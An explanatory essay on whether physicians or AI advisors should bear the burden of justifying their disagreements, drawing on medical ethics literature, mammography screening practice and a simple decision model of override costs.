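# Who must justify a disagreement between a human and an AI advisor

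## What it means to justify a disagreement

People and the AI systems that advise them sometimes reach different answers. For instance, a physician may read a patient's CT scan as normal while an AI system flags an abnormality in the same images. The physician can change her mind and order more tests, or she can dismiss the flag. A hospital might require her to write down why she is dismissing it, or it might ignore any flag that comes without supporting evidence. These policies would catch different mistakes, and they put the work of explaining on different parties.

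*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) treats as a disagreement any situation where the system's output differs from what the clinician would prefer to do. The paper adds that the word does not imply that the machine has beliefs. In this setting, an AI advisor is a system that recommends an answer or an action while a person keeps the final decision; simple alerts and risk scores also count. A clinician overrides the advisor if she decides against its recommendation, and defers to it if she adopts its answer in place of her own. A dissent is an output that contradicts what she has decided or intends to do.

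German breast screening has a case very close to the scan case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software with a "safety net" feature. The radiologist reads the mammogram first. If she marks it as unsuspicious but the model has scored it as highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious region marked on the images, which gives her a little evidence for the suggestion. She then reviews her decision and chooses whether to accept or reject the suggestion.

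### Reasons and defaults

The burden of justification is the duty to give reasons for one's side of a disagreement. (Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, suggest "burden for justification" as a better name for what medical ethicists had been calling the burden of proof.) The default is the answer that stands if neither side gives sufficient reasons. It is easy to run these together, but a hospital can set them separately, and the scan case allows all four combinations:

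| | The physician's reading is the default | The AI's flag is the default |
|---|---|---|
| The physician must give reasons | She types a reason for dismissing the flag, and the scan counts as normal however poor the reason is | The patient gets further tests unless the physician's reason satisfies a reviewer |
| The AI must give reasons | The flag lapses unless the system shows what in the image set it off | The system must display its evidence, but the patient gets further tests even if the evidence is thin |

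In the most familiar examples of a burden of proof, whoever must give reasons also loses by failing to give them. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) discusses two such examples. In a criminal court, the prosecution must support its charge, and the accused goes free if it fails. With a tax return, it is efficient to ask the taxpayer for evidence because the taxpayer has the receipts, and in many jurisdictions the tax authority's own estimate stands if no satisfactory return arrives. In the top left cell of the table, however, the physician must give a reason but loses nothing by giving a bad one. This duty might still make her think again, or it might just annoy her, and only experiments can show which.

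Legal rules can also establish whose decision stands by default without settling who must give reasons. The European Union's AI Act, in a clause that Pozzi and colleagues quote, requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The clause protects the person's power to make the final decision but does not settle whether she has to explain it.

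In one example from Aijaz and colleagues, a man needs to borrow a ladder to clean the gutters. His default should be to stay on the ground unless he has good evidence that the ladder is safe, because a fall would be much worse than a dirty gutter. He doesn't need any evidence that the ladder is *unsafe*. The same reasoning makes further tests the default when the evidence is unclear, if a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan. This default favours an action rather than a party, so when the AI and the physician disagree, it supports whichever one raises the alarm.

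The same philosophers separate being required to *have* good reasons from being required to *provide* them. They compare this to a visa, which a foreign visitor to the United States needs the whole time but has to show only on certain occasions, such as at the airport. Either side in a disagreement may have good reasons that it cannot provide. Someone in pain knows it but can't show the evidence to anyone else. A physician with long experience may have what Pozzi and colleagues call a trained gut feeling about a patient, and struggle to explain it in a text box. An AI system may have an excellent record on scans of this kind but be able to show only a score. A rule that demands reasons therefore tests directly whether a party can provide them, and only indirectly whether it has them.

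### Where the burden can fall

The burden of justifying a disagreement can fall on the human. *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) holds that when a second opinion contradicts the first, the physician in charge must justify the disagreement because she is responsible for the final decision.

The duty to justify a disagreement can fall on the AI, in which case its dissent carries no weight until the system has supported it. Since a machine has no duties, this means that the people who build and install it must make it produce reasons along with its answers.

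The duty to justify a disagreement can fall on both the physician and the AI system. The physician writes why she considers the scan normal, the system marks the suspicious region and states what is suspicious about it, and whoever decides can compare the two explanations. Jongsma and Sand would extend the duty to cases where the physician and the system agree, since the two might have reached the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence.

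Sometimes neither the human nor the advisor has to justify a disagreement. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* describes an emergency department in Korea whose database logged each override of a medication alert, but not the reason for it or what happened to the patient. Physicians had less to type as a result, but the researchers could not determine from the log whether the overrides were clinically appropriate.

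Finally, the disagreement can go to a third person. Kempt and Nagel propose this for diagnosis, under a "rule of disagreement" that calls in a second physician when the AI contradicts the first. The third person may still want reasons from the physician and the system, or may prefer to look at the scan without hearing any. The third person might also reach a third answer, so this arrangement needs a default, as all the others do.

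The German screening programme has a third party of this kind, but only a radiologist can call on it. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and if at least one finds it suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. An alert from the software's safety net leads to a conference only if it persuades one of the radiologists that the examination is suspicious. If both call the mammogram unsuspicious and reject any alert they see, their reading stands.

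### How heavy the burden can be

"She must justify the override" can mean anything from a mouse click to an argument with the head of department. From lightest to heaviest, the usual forms for a human are these:

1. One click. The physician closes the flag, and the log shows at most that it appeared and that she closed it.
2. A coded reason. She picks an explanation from a menu.
3. Free text. She writes in her own words, which takes longer but lets her give a reason that nobody thought to put on the menu.
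4. A reason that colleagues can see. Researchers call a prompt of this kind an accountable justification: her words go into the record, where others can later read them.
5. A superior's approval. She has to persuade someone senior before the override takes effect.
6. A hard stop. She cannot get past the alert alone, or can do so only with great effort.

The first four can leave the default with the physician, whose decision takes effect once she has clicked or typed. The last two shift the default away from her, because her decision does not take effect until the superior agrees or someone lifts the hard stop. That is a much bigger change than a longer text box. Any comparison of "light" and "heavy" justification that includes hard stops is therefore partly a comparison of who makes the final decision.

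An override reason, the coded or free-text explanation a person records, also need not be a reason to think the advisor is wrong. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of studies on medication alerts, includes "will monitor as recommended", "will adjust the dose" and "patient has already tolerated" among its examples of appropriate reasons for overriding a warning about a dose. Only a clinician who gives the last reason disputes that the warning matters for this patient, since one who gives either of the others accepts the warning and promises to deal with it another way.

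An AI can also be required to justify a disagreement more or less fully. The least demanding requirement is a statement of confidence. The German screening model internally scores every examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). A physician can learn from such a score how strongly the system leans, but not why. Providing evidence is more demanding. For example, the system can mark a region on the mammogram for the physician to check. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer et al., 2022) describes a common form of evidence for decisions based on data, in which the system lists the features that counted most towards its output and the weight of each.

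An argument goes beyond presenting evidence by connecting it to a conclusion and comparing that conclusion with the alternative. Jakubik and colleagues describe a "why not" explanation, which gives the user the reason the system recommends one option rather than another. Their variant shows the expected result of each option, such as the predicted return from granting a loan and from refusing it.

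The most demanding form of justification is answering objections. Suppose the physician replies that the same shadow appears on a scan from five years ago and hasn't grown. Between two doctors, the burden would then shift to whoever still finds the shadow suspicious. A conventional alert can't respond to the objection, which is roughly why Kempt and Nagel describe diagnostic systems as mostly accurate but "unchallengeable". A language model can respond, but its response may not reflect what produced the flag.

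### Four ways a disagreement can end

Suppose the scan either shows disease or does not, so that exactly one of the two parties is right. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set out the four possible results, following a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues. In the terms used above they are:

| | The AI was right | The person was right |
|---|---|---|
| The person overrides | Wrong override | Right override |
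| The person defers | Right deference | Wrong deference |

Wrongly overriding the AI is underreliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines as rejecting correct advice. Wrongly deferring to it is overreliance, or accepting incorrect advice. Two rates summarise how well someone handles disagreements: how often she keeps her answer when she was right, and how often she switches when the AI was right. Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who never takes the AI's advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

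To fill in the table, a researcher has to know what the person thought before she saw the advice. Von Felten and colleagues point out that if she and the system agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. The table also fits some disagreements badly. In a hypothetical case from Pozzi and colleagues, a system recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a small clot in the lung, while the physician prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. On reflection, she may settle on a short course of the drugs. That is not quite an override or deference, and both original answers may have been wrong.

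Even where the table fits, you can tell very little from the override rate (the share of recommendations that people reject) about which cells the cases fell into. Jakubik and colleagues show this with simple arithmetic. Suppose an AI is right in eight of twelve yes-or-no cases and a person overrides it in four, an override rate of one third. If she overrides the AI's four errors, she is right in all twelve cases. If she instead overrides four correct recommendations, she also accepts the four errors and is right in only four cases.

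More generally, for yes-or-no questions, let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $o$ the share of cases in which the person overrides it, and $q$ the share of those overrides that are right. Her final accuracy is then

$$a + o(2q - 1)$$

so overriding helps exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. An override log gives $o$. Whether a demand for reasons does any good depends largely on what it does to $q$, and a policy that cuts overrides in half could raise $q$, lower it or leave it alone.

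Even $o$ depends on what counts as an override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counts an override when a physician leaves the prescription unchanged, and also when a physician drops the order but prescribes the same drug to the same patient within 48 hours. A log of first responses alone would record the second physician as having accepted the advice.

Finding $q$ is harder because it requires knowing the correct answer. When a radiologist accepts the safety net's alert and the consensus conference shares the suspicion, the woman comes back for further examination, which usually shows whether she has cancer. When the radiologist rejects the alert, there is often no further test. Eisemann and colleagues write that they do not yet know whether radiologists were right to reject these alerts or missed cancers, and that finding out will take two to three years of follow-up.

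Hospital researchers often have reviewers judge overrides of alerts by stated criteria, and call an override "appropriate" if it meets them. The reviewers check the recorded reason against the patient's chart and the relevant guidelines. This measures whether the decision was defensible, which isn't quite the same as whether it turned out well, because a physician can have a good reason for dismissing an alert and still be wrong about the patient.

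The truth can be even harder to establish in scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to let people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided, such as a very large program or a research plan. A person who rejects the AI's answer there may never get a test that shows who was right, as a biopsy can. Much therefore depends on which reasons she hears and what happens if they fail to convince her, and the designer of the oversight method has to decide both. In one such method, two AIs debate opposing answers before a human judge.

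## Philosophical arguments about who owes reasons

Philosophers who write about disagreements between physicians and AI systems mostly argue from accuracy or from responsibility. If the system is right more often than the physician, it seems odd for her to reject its advice without explaining why. On the other hand, only she can answer to the patient for the decision. Both arguments require the physician to justify her decision, but they differ on whose judgment should prevail and whether she can justify it alone.

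### Deferring to the more accurate party

The clearest argument from accuracy comes from Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. It runs roughly like this:

1. A practitioner who knows of a source that is more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable than she is should treat it as an expert and align her verdict with it.
2. AI systems will eventually be such sources in some areas of medicine.
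3. So practitioners in those areas will have an obligation, other things being equal, to adopt the system's verdict.

An analogy supports the first premise. A general practitioner who can't interpret an MRI scan should adopt a specialist's reading. If an AI system outperforms the specialist in every way that the specialist outperforms the general practitioner, the specialist should adopt the system's reading. The second premise is mostly an assumption. Bjerring and Busch consider only systems that outperform people, and set aside the field's "childhood diseases", such as results that other researchers struggle to reproduce.

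On this view, the AI's verdict is the default and its record is enough to justify it, while a physician who departs from the verdict needs an excuse. Bjerring and Busch mention two possible excuses in a footnote: practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, and a patient's right to withdraw from AI-assisted care. Pozzi and colleagues object to the word "excused" because it ranks a clinician's trained eye below the machine's output from the start.

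Even if you grant both premises, they concern average performance, and a physician who disagrees with the system wants to know who is right about this patient. Bjerring and Busch cite a study of retinal scans in which a deep learning system had an error rate of 5.5% and the two best specialists had 6.7% and 6.8%. Suppose, for simplicity, that the question had been yes-or-no and that the system and the better specialist had disagreed in 6% of cases. Given their error rates, the system would have been right in 3.6% of all cases and the specialist in 2.4%. The system would therefore have been right in 60% of the disagreements, and a specialist who always deferred would have given up the right answer in the other 40%. That's a reason to lean towards the system, but a weak reason to stop investigating. The argument gets much stronger with a bigger gap. If the system's error rate fell to 1% and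 the specialist's stayed at 6.7%, the system would be right in at least 87% of their disagreements.

Bjerring and Busch argue that the obligation to defer conflicts with another ideal, in which physician and patient decide together on the basis of shared information. They don't conclude that physicians should simply obey. They imagine a network that uses hundreds of variables to estimate that a patient, Mary, has a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. Mary asks why *her* risk is so high, and the physician can only cite the network's record. In a second version, the network ranks surgical removal of both breasts far above the hormonal treatment Mary prefers. The physician can describe the side effects of each but can't explain why the hormonal treatment scored so badly. Mary may still refuse the surgery, and Bjerring and Busch accept that she and her physician can look for something that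 suits her values better. The obligation to defer therefore applies more clearly to the physician's beliefs about the odds than to her actions.

Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, discuss a case in which nobody assumes that the system is better. As Pozzi and colleagues describe it, a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence, and she can't examine how the algorithm got its answer. Since its developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts, Grote and Berens write, "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice". The thought seems to be that she is one dermatologist against several. But those experts never saw this lesion. They judged other patients' lesions, and whether the algorithm has extrapolated correctly from those judgements to this patient is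 the very thing in dispute. (Grote and Berens aren't general advocates of deference either. Their thesis is that these algorithms bring trade-offs, in what clinicians can know and in ethics.)

### Responsibility and the rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel don't need the AI to be better than the physician. Their argument applies to any system accurate enough for a hospital to consider using it as a second opinion:

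1. The physician in charge is responsible for the final diagnosis.
2. A second opinion from a fellow expert weighs as much as her own, so she may not dismiss it without justification.
3. Two physicians who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other, or until they see that they need more evidence.
4. An AI system neither gives reasons nor responds to them.
5. So a physician whom an AI contradicts owes a justification that she has no proper way to work out, and she should consult another physician.

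Kempt and Nagel's conclusion, the rule of disagreement, covers systems that form a complete diagnosis of their own, not tools that supply a piece of information. If the system confirms the doctor's diagnosis, she can proceed. Kempt and Nagel make an exception for places without doctors, where they think the need for any diagnosis at all outweighs worries about responsibility.

Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an odd example. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. He disagrees with her, then dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel hold that she may not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer bear responsibility for it. But it is hard to see why a diagnosis should be less credible because the person who made it can no longer be blamed. The example does support finding someone else to talk to, but because she can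 no longer ask him about his diagnosis, a reason that has little to do with responsibility.

The rule adds a consultation, but the physician in charge still decides. If the second physician agrees with the AI, the two physicians can discuss their disagreement. If he proposes a third diagnosis, they can discuss that too, but neither can bring the AI into the discussion.

The rule is also easy to evade. Kempt and Nagel, in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, foresee physicians letting the system answer first and then fitting their own diagnosis to its answer. No disagreement would appear, so no second physician would see the case. As one remedy, Kempt and Nagel suggest a purely reactive system, which answers only after the physician has proposed a diagnosis. The safety net in German breast screening follows this order.

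The third premise, that physicians who seek a second opinion exchange reasons, seems the most doubtful. They sometimes do, but in German breast screening, one of Kempt and Nagel's own examples, the two radiologists confer only if at least one of them is suspicious. Part of the value there comes from having a second person check, which doesn't require any conversation. Kempt and Nagel reject the view that a second opinion is just more evidence for the physician to weigh because, in their reconstruction, doctors treat each other's opinions as the judgements of equals. That is surely true of some second opinions. Where it isn't, a physician can weigh an AI's dissent as evidence without debating it, much as she would weigh an unexpected blood test result.

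Whether the rule saves labour depends on current practice. If a hospital now gets a second physician's opinion in a share $s$ of cases, and the AI would contradict the first physician in a share $d$, switching to the rule reduces the number of second opinions only if $d < s$. Where every case gets two readings, as in German screening, the rule would probably eliminate most of the second readings. It would add work in a department where physicians rarely consult each other.

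### Whether agreement needs reasons too

Jongsma and Sand argue against the assumption that agreement removes the need for justification. They start with human colleagues. A physician who asks for a second opinion already has to justify why her confidence was low, why she chose this colleague and what she learned from him, whether or not he agrees with her. Two physicians can also reach the same diagnosis through different rules of thumb, or by coincidence, so she can't know that they really agree until she hears his reasons. On this view, expertise doesn't guarantee a good judgement, so physicians have to re-establish it in each difficult case by comparing reasons.

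Jongsma and Sand then apply this to AI. They accept Kempt and Nagel's premise that an opaque system can't exchange reasons. It follows that a physician can't justify treating the system's output as confirmation any more than she can justify rejecting it. If she needs a second physician because she can't exchange reasons with the AI, she also needs one when it agrees with her. Every case would then need two physicians as well as the AI, which would take longer than working without the AI. Jongsma and Sand regard this as a considerable reason to reject the rule.

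The retina example illustrates their worry. Under its assumed numbers, the system and the specialist would agree on a *wrong* answer in 3.1% of all cases. If their errors were independent, the figure would be about 0.4%, so a lot depends on whether the same scans are difficult for people and machines. Pozzi and colleagues borrow the term "false confirmation" for when a physician becomes surer of a mistake because the machine made the same one.

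However, agreement may need less justification than disagreement. In the same example, when both parties agree, they are wrong about 3.3% of the time. When they disagree, even a physician who always follows the better party is wrong 40% of the time, about twelve times as often. An hour of a second physician's time would therefore do far more good if spent on disagreements. But because agreements are so common, they contain more of the remaining errors (3.1% of all cases, against 2.4%), and a hospital that never checked agreements would not discover those errors. It could send every disagreement and a random sample of agreements to a second physician. This would avoid doubling the workload while still respecting the symmetry that Jongsma and Sand defend.

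They propose two other remedies: making systems easier to interpret, and training physicians in their new oversight duties, such as checking whether a system is losing accuracy or receiving poor data. They also accept that opacity matters less in simple visual tasks like classifying skin lesions, where the connection between what the model measures and the disease is well understood.

### Telling kinds of disagreement apart

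The arguments so far treat all disagreements alike. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, divide them by where the fault lies, using three breast cancer cases. In the first, the physician has copied the treatment history incorrectly and the system has it right, so the conflict is a *mistake*. In the second, the system reports late-stage cancer in a woman with no complaints because it has misread the images, which is a *malfunction*. In the third, the physician sees no cancer, the system indicates an early stage, and she can see how it might have reached that result. Only this last conflict is a *meaningful disagreement*, which requires that the physician can interpret the system's output as an assessment of the evidence and accepts that she might be wrong.

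In a meaningful disagreement, Kempt and colleagues let the physician make the final decision, which they call her "prerogative to be wrong", instead of sending her to a colleague as the rule of disagreement would. But she must have adequate reasons for rejecting the system's diagnosis, even if she is willing to take full responsibility for the outcome. They describe this burden as ethical rather than epistemic, because it comes from her responsibility for the patient and doesn't depend on the system knowing more than she does. In their conclusion, however, they say their account doesn't shift the burden of justification towards physicians. This is hard to reconcile with requiring her to have reasons, but perhaps they mean that she doesn't have to defend her expertise against the machine's. They worry in particular about "shadow expertise", where a physician competes with a system that can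 never take the blame. Following Grote and Berens, they expect such a physician to become reluctant to suggest rare diagnoses.

This scheme is hard to apply because people usually learn who was at fault only after investigating. The second patient's case looks like a malfunction because someone went back to the images. Until then, the physician knows only that her answer differs from the system's, so she has to investigate before she can know which of these duties she has.

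Pozzi and colleagues instead use a treatment decision to classify disagreements by their source. Their patient is 75, has a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease, and arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in a minor branch of the lung's arteries. Pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of untreated patients, but clots this small may not need treatment, especially in someone who bleeds easily. Clinical guidelines don't settle the question. A hypothetical system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians and has been in routine use for over five years, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr. Parker, prefers close monitoring without drugs. The patient seems stable and has told her about bad experiences with blood thinners.

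Pozzi and colleagues object that if Dr. Parker deferred to the AI, she would be discarding what she saw and what the patient told her. They add that researchers often exaggerate how well medical AI performs. This second objection weakens as systems improve, and Bjerring and Busch had assumed superior performance anyway. A more durable objection is that accuracy is a poor measure of treatment advice, because there may be no single correct answer to score it against.

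Guidelines from bodies such as the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association call for clinicians to be able to override AI. Pozzi and colleagues object that the guidelines don't specify when to do so, and that a physician who dismisses the AI system PE-TER outright might never consider the compromise of a short course of blood thinners. They also mention a 2015 rollercoaster accident at Alton Towers, in which five people were seriously injured after a person overruled a computerised safety system, though they concede that documented medical equivalents are lacking. Their criticism of the guidelines is slightly unfair, since allowing clinicians to override AI is different from advising them to do it.

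Should she call a colleague? The treatment works only if the patient gets it promptly, so waiting could do harm. The colleague might also recommend something else again, such as clot-dissolving drugs, and he has biases of his own. (Kempt and Nagel proposed their rule for diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues are the ones who extend it to treatment.)

Their alternative is to ask first what the disagreement is about. It may be about the available evidence, since PE-TER may rely mainly on the scan while Dr. Parker has met the patient. It may be about how much weight to give evidence they share, such as the earlier bleeding. Or it may be about values. Both recommendations are cautious, but PE-TER's guards against another clot and Dr. Parker's against a haemorrhage. If one side lacks evidence, the other can share it, or a test can be repeated. A conflict between two risks seems to call for a conversation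 with the patient, who bears both. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether physicians should tell patients that the AI disagreed, but when the dispute is about values, it's hard to see how the patient could have a proper say without knowing.

This seems right but incomplete, because sorting disagreements takes reasons from both sides. For example, the paper describes PE-TER comparing the patient with others who are stable and generally healthy, although this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. Dr. Parker would want to know that first, and she couldn't learn it from a recommendation alone.

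Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't have one standard protocol for all disagreements, and that some disagreements need no resolution. But even if two colleagues disagree about a clot for years, the patient either gets the drug tonight or doesn't. A hospital that welcomes disagreement therefore still needs a default.

### What survives if the AI can argue

Most of these authors had in mind systems that produce a classification or a score. A language model can state reasons, take in what the physician noticed at the bedside and answer her objections. That affects the arguments to different degrees:

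| Argument | What depends on opacity | What remains if the system can state reasons and answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bjerring and Busch | The conflict between deferring and deciding together with the patient | The obligation to adopt a superior source's verdict |
| Grote and Berens | The physician's difficulty in judging how much weight the output deserves | The system's record, as one consideration among several |
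| Kempt and Nagel | The need for a second physician to reason with | The physician's responsibility, and with it her duty to justify the decision |
| Jongsma and Sand | The claim that she can't justify relying on the AI's agreement | The duty to have a reason for relying on it |
| Pozzi and colleagues | Much of the difficulty in finding out why the two differ | Differences in values, and evidence that nobody has given the system |

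The rule of disagreement is weakened the most, but only if what a language model produces counts as reasons. Kempt and Nagel doubted that explanation tools could provide reasons. They discuss LIME, a method that summarises which features mattered most to a model's output, and argue that the physician has to interpret this summary using her own assumptions. The summary gives her material for constructing a reason, whereas a colleague would give her the reason himself.

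A language model does supply something in the form of a reason, though that reason may not be what produced the answer. Kempt and Nagel don't ask physicians to report what produced theirs. They write that experts explaining a diagnosis refer to evidence and theories, not to their own mental pathways. By that standard, if a model says that a shadow has irregular edges, and the physician looks and finds that it does, she has a reason to take the diagnosis seriously, whatever happened inside the model. She does need to know what drove the output if she wants to recognise a malfunction or predict how the system will do on the next patient.

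The other half of their premise is that an AI doesn't *respond* to reasons. They warn against letting physicians adjust a system's settings until its results seem sensible, because the system would then only confirm what the physicians already thought. A language model that gives way whenever a physician insists would have the same defect. To take a colleague's place, it would have to change its answer for good objections but not for bad ones. Experiments are needed to show whether such exchanges help people judge better, and Pozzi and colleagues cite signs that explanations can give users a false sense of justification.

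Physicians can give some reasons for trusting an AI system's advice even when the system is opaque. They already prescribe drugs that work by unknown mechanisms. Bjerring and Busch reply that the physician can at least tell the patient who took part in the drug's trials and how well it worked. But a hospital could collect similar facts about an AI system, such as its error rate among women over seventy, without understanding how it works. A patient couldn't learn from these facts why her risk is high, but she could judge how far to trust the estimate.

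### When an unequal burden is legitimate

Nearly all of these arguments leave the physician with more to justify than the system. Aijaz and colleagues offer a way to check whether that is fair. It builds on their distinction between an attitudinal burden, to have good reasons, and a dialectical burden, to provide them. They argue that different conditions make an unequal split of each burden legitimate.

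An attitudinal burden should be unequal only when being wrong in one direction is worse than being wrong in the other, as with the unsafe ladder. They contrast this with someone who is late for an appointment and comes to a fork in the road. A wrong turn is equally bad either way, so both options need equally good evidence. If people only want to know the truth, the standard should be the same for both sides. So neither "the AI said so" nor "the physician said so" justifies a lower standard of evidence in itself. The risk of missing a tumour may justify one, whichever party raises the alarm. The embolism case looks more like the fork in the road, because the patient could die of a clot or of a haemorrhage and the guidelines don't favour either option.

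Dialectical burdens are unequal much more often, because people have limited time and need efficient ways of finding things out. Aijaz and colleagues describe three common situations:

- A reliable source says something plausible. Whoever doubts it should explain why. If a stranger at a party says that his name is Chris, asking him to prove it wastes everyone's time.
- Someone makes a surprising or outrageous claim, such as a report of cold fusion. The person who makes it should support it.
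- One party has easy access to the evidence, as taxpayers do. That party should produce it.

The case for asking physicians to explain their overrides is strongest in the first situation, but that situation only covers systems with an established record on the kind of patient in question. The record must also show more than a small advantage. Aijaz and colleagues argue that a slight edge for one view over its rival is not in general a reason to treat new evidence for and against it differently, and they doubt that so small a difference shifts the dialectical burden. The case for asking for an explanation is much stronger with a system that is right in 87% of its disagreements with a specialist than with one that is right in 60%, which is probably too slight an edge.

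The second situation can put the burden on the AI. An alert for late-stage cancer in a woman who feels perfectly well needs support before anyone acts on it, even if the system is usually reliable. The third divides the burden between them, so neither has to prove the whole case. Only the system or its builders can easily show what in the data led to its recommendation, and only Dr. Parker can easily report how the patient looked and what the patient said.

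Aijaz and colleagues add that outside institutions such as courts, dialectical burdens are usually rules of thumb with many exceptions. A hospital that builds one into its software makes it a strict rule, and then it matters how hard the rule is to follow. On their account, the weight of a burden depends partly on how easily a reasonably well-informed person could meet it. Dr. Parker can type "bad experiences with blood thinners" in a few seconds, but she would need much longer to explain why a patient looks well to an experienced eye.

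## A decision model of the cost of giving reasons

A physician who must give a reason each time she overrides the AI's advice may override it less often, even if the reason takes only seconds to type. Whether that is good depends on which overrides she gives up. A simple model can make this precise.

### The threshold for overriding

Suppose that a person and an AI advisor disagree and that exactly one of them is right. Let $q$ be the probability that the person is right, given that they disagree. Let $L$ be the loss from a wrong decision. Let $c$ be the cost of giving a reason (time, effort or awkwardness, in the same units as $L$), which she pays only if she overrides. Overriding then has an expected cost of $(1-q)L + c$, and deferring has an expected cost of $qL$. Overriding is cheaper when

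$$q > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2L}$$

If reasons cost nothing, she follows whichever side is more likely to be right. If $c = 0.3L$, she overrides only when she is more than 65% likely to be right. If $c = L$, she never overrides, even when she is certain that the AI is wrong.

The effect depends on $c$ relative to $L$. If the effort of typing a sentence is a hundredth of the loss from a wrong decision, the threshold only moves from 50% to 50.5%. So the model predicts that a text box will change few decisions about possible tumours and many more about trivial alerts. This assumes that the physician feels the full loss. If she will never find out about her mistake, her own $L$ may be much smaller than the patient's.

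Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar condition without requiring anyone to give reasons. Their cost is the effort of working out an answer instead of accepting the AI's, and when exactly one side is right, their condition reduces to the threshold above. So even someone who knows exactly how accurate both sides are will defer too often if thinking takes effort. Having to give reasons would add to that effort. This is probably less of a problem when the person answers before seeing the advice, as in German breast screening, because she has already done most of the thinking.

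A hospital might also blame a physician more for a wrong override than for wrongly following the AI. Let $d$ be this extra penalty. Overriding now costs $(1-q)(L+d) + c$ in expectation, and the threshold becomes

$$q > \frac{L + d + c}{2L + d}$$

With $c = 0$, a penalty $d$ of about $0.86L$ produces the same 65% threshold as $c = 0.3L$ with no penalty. But $d$ doesn't deter someone who is certain she's right, because she doesn't expect to be penalized, while $c$ applies whether she's right or wrong. This matters in the uncommon cases where a person correctly spots an algorithm's error. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls these "broken leg" cases, after the psychologist Paul Meehl. In such a case, a large $c$ can stop even a confident person from overriding the algorithm, which a large $d$ can't do.

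Limiting the number of overrides would have much the same effect as charging for each one. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models caseworkers who can depart from an algorithm's recommendations only a limited number of times. Each override leaves fewer for later, so a caseworker should save them for cases where the gain is large enough.

### A worked example

Consider 100 disagreements in which the person's chance of being right varies:

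| Cases | Person's true $q$ | Right answers if she overrides | Right answers if she defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 | 4 | 36 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 9 | 21 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 11 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 4 |

Always deferring gives 70 right answers. The best rule for choosing between the two sides based on $q$ is to override in the last 30 cases, which gives 74.

A calibrated person, whose estimate of $q$ is correct, gets those 74 when $c = 0$. At $c = 0.3L$, no case reaches her threshold of 0.65, so she always defers and gets 70, and the requirement to give reasons has prevented only overrides that were worth making.

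Someone who overstates $q$ by 0.25 estimates it as 0.35, 0.55, 0.8 and 0.85 in the four groups. When $c = 0$, she overrides the AI in the last 60 cases, including 30 in which it is right 70% of the time, and gets 62 right. When $c = 0.3L$, she overrides it only in the last 30 cases and gets 74 right.

| | Reasons are free | Each reason costs $0.3L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated person | 74 | 70 |
| Person who overstates $q$ by 0.25 | 62 | 74 |

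So the same requirement harms one person and helps the other. In general, a cost of $c$ exactly offsets an overestimate of $c/(2L)$, so the exact offset here would be a cost of $0.5L$. But any cost between $0.1L$ and $0.6L$ would get the overconfident person to 74. A hospital can't easily choose the right cost without knowing how overconfident its physicians are.

If a hospital employs both overconfident and calibrated people and must have one rule for everyone, requiring reasons increases the number of right answers when more than a quarter of the staff are overconfident. But writing reasons also takes time that the staff could spend on something else. The overconfident person avoids 12 wrong decisions but writes 30 reasons, and the time this takes is as large a loss as 9 wrong decisions. Her net gain is therefore only $3L$, while the calibrated person loses $4L$. With this time included,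 the requirement is a net benefit only if more than four sevenths of the staff are overconfident.

The overconfident person benefits this much because she still ranks the cases correctly, so the cost deters her worst overrides first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) distinguishes taking too little advice from being unable to tell right advice from wrong. A cost on overriding directly addresses only the first problem. If she picked her overrides at random, about 30% of them would be right, and making fewer of them would bring her closer to the 70 right answers she would get by always deferring, but never above 70.

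### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is probably that writing a reason could change $q$. A physician who tries to explain why a shadow is harmless may notice that she can't. Suppose that writing a reason exposes a share $e$ of her mistakes, in which case she switches to the AI's answer, and that it never talks her out of a right answer. If she knows this in advance, she will start writing when

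$$q > \frac{(1-e)L + c}{(2-e)L}$$

With $e = 1/3$ and $c = 0.3L$, the threshold falls from 0.65 to 0.58. The calibrated person would then write reasons in the ten cases where $q$ is 0.6 and get about 73 right answers, nearly as many as with no requirement. Writing reasons could also have the opposite effect, since someone who has just argued for her answer may become more attached to it.

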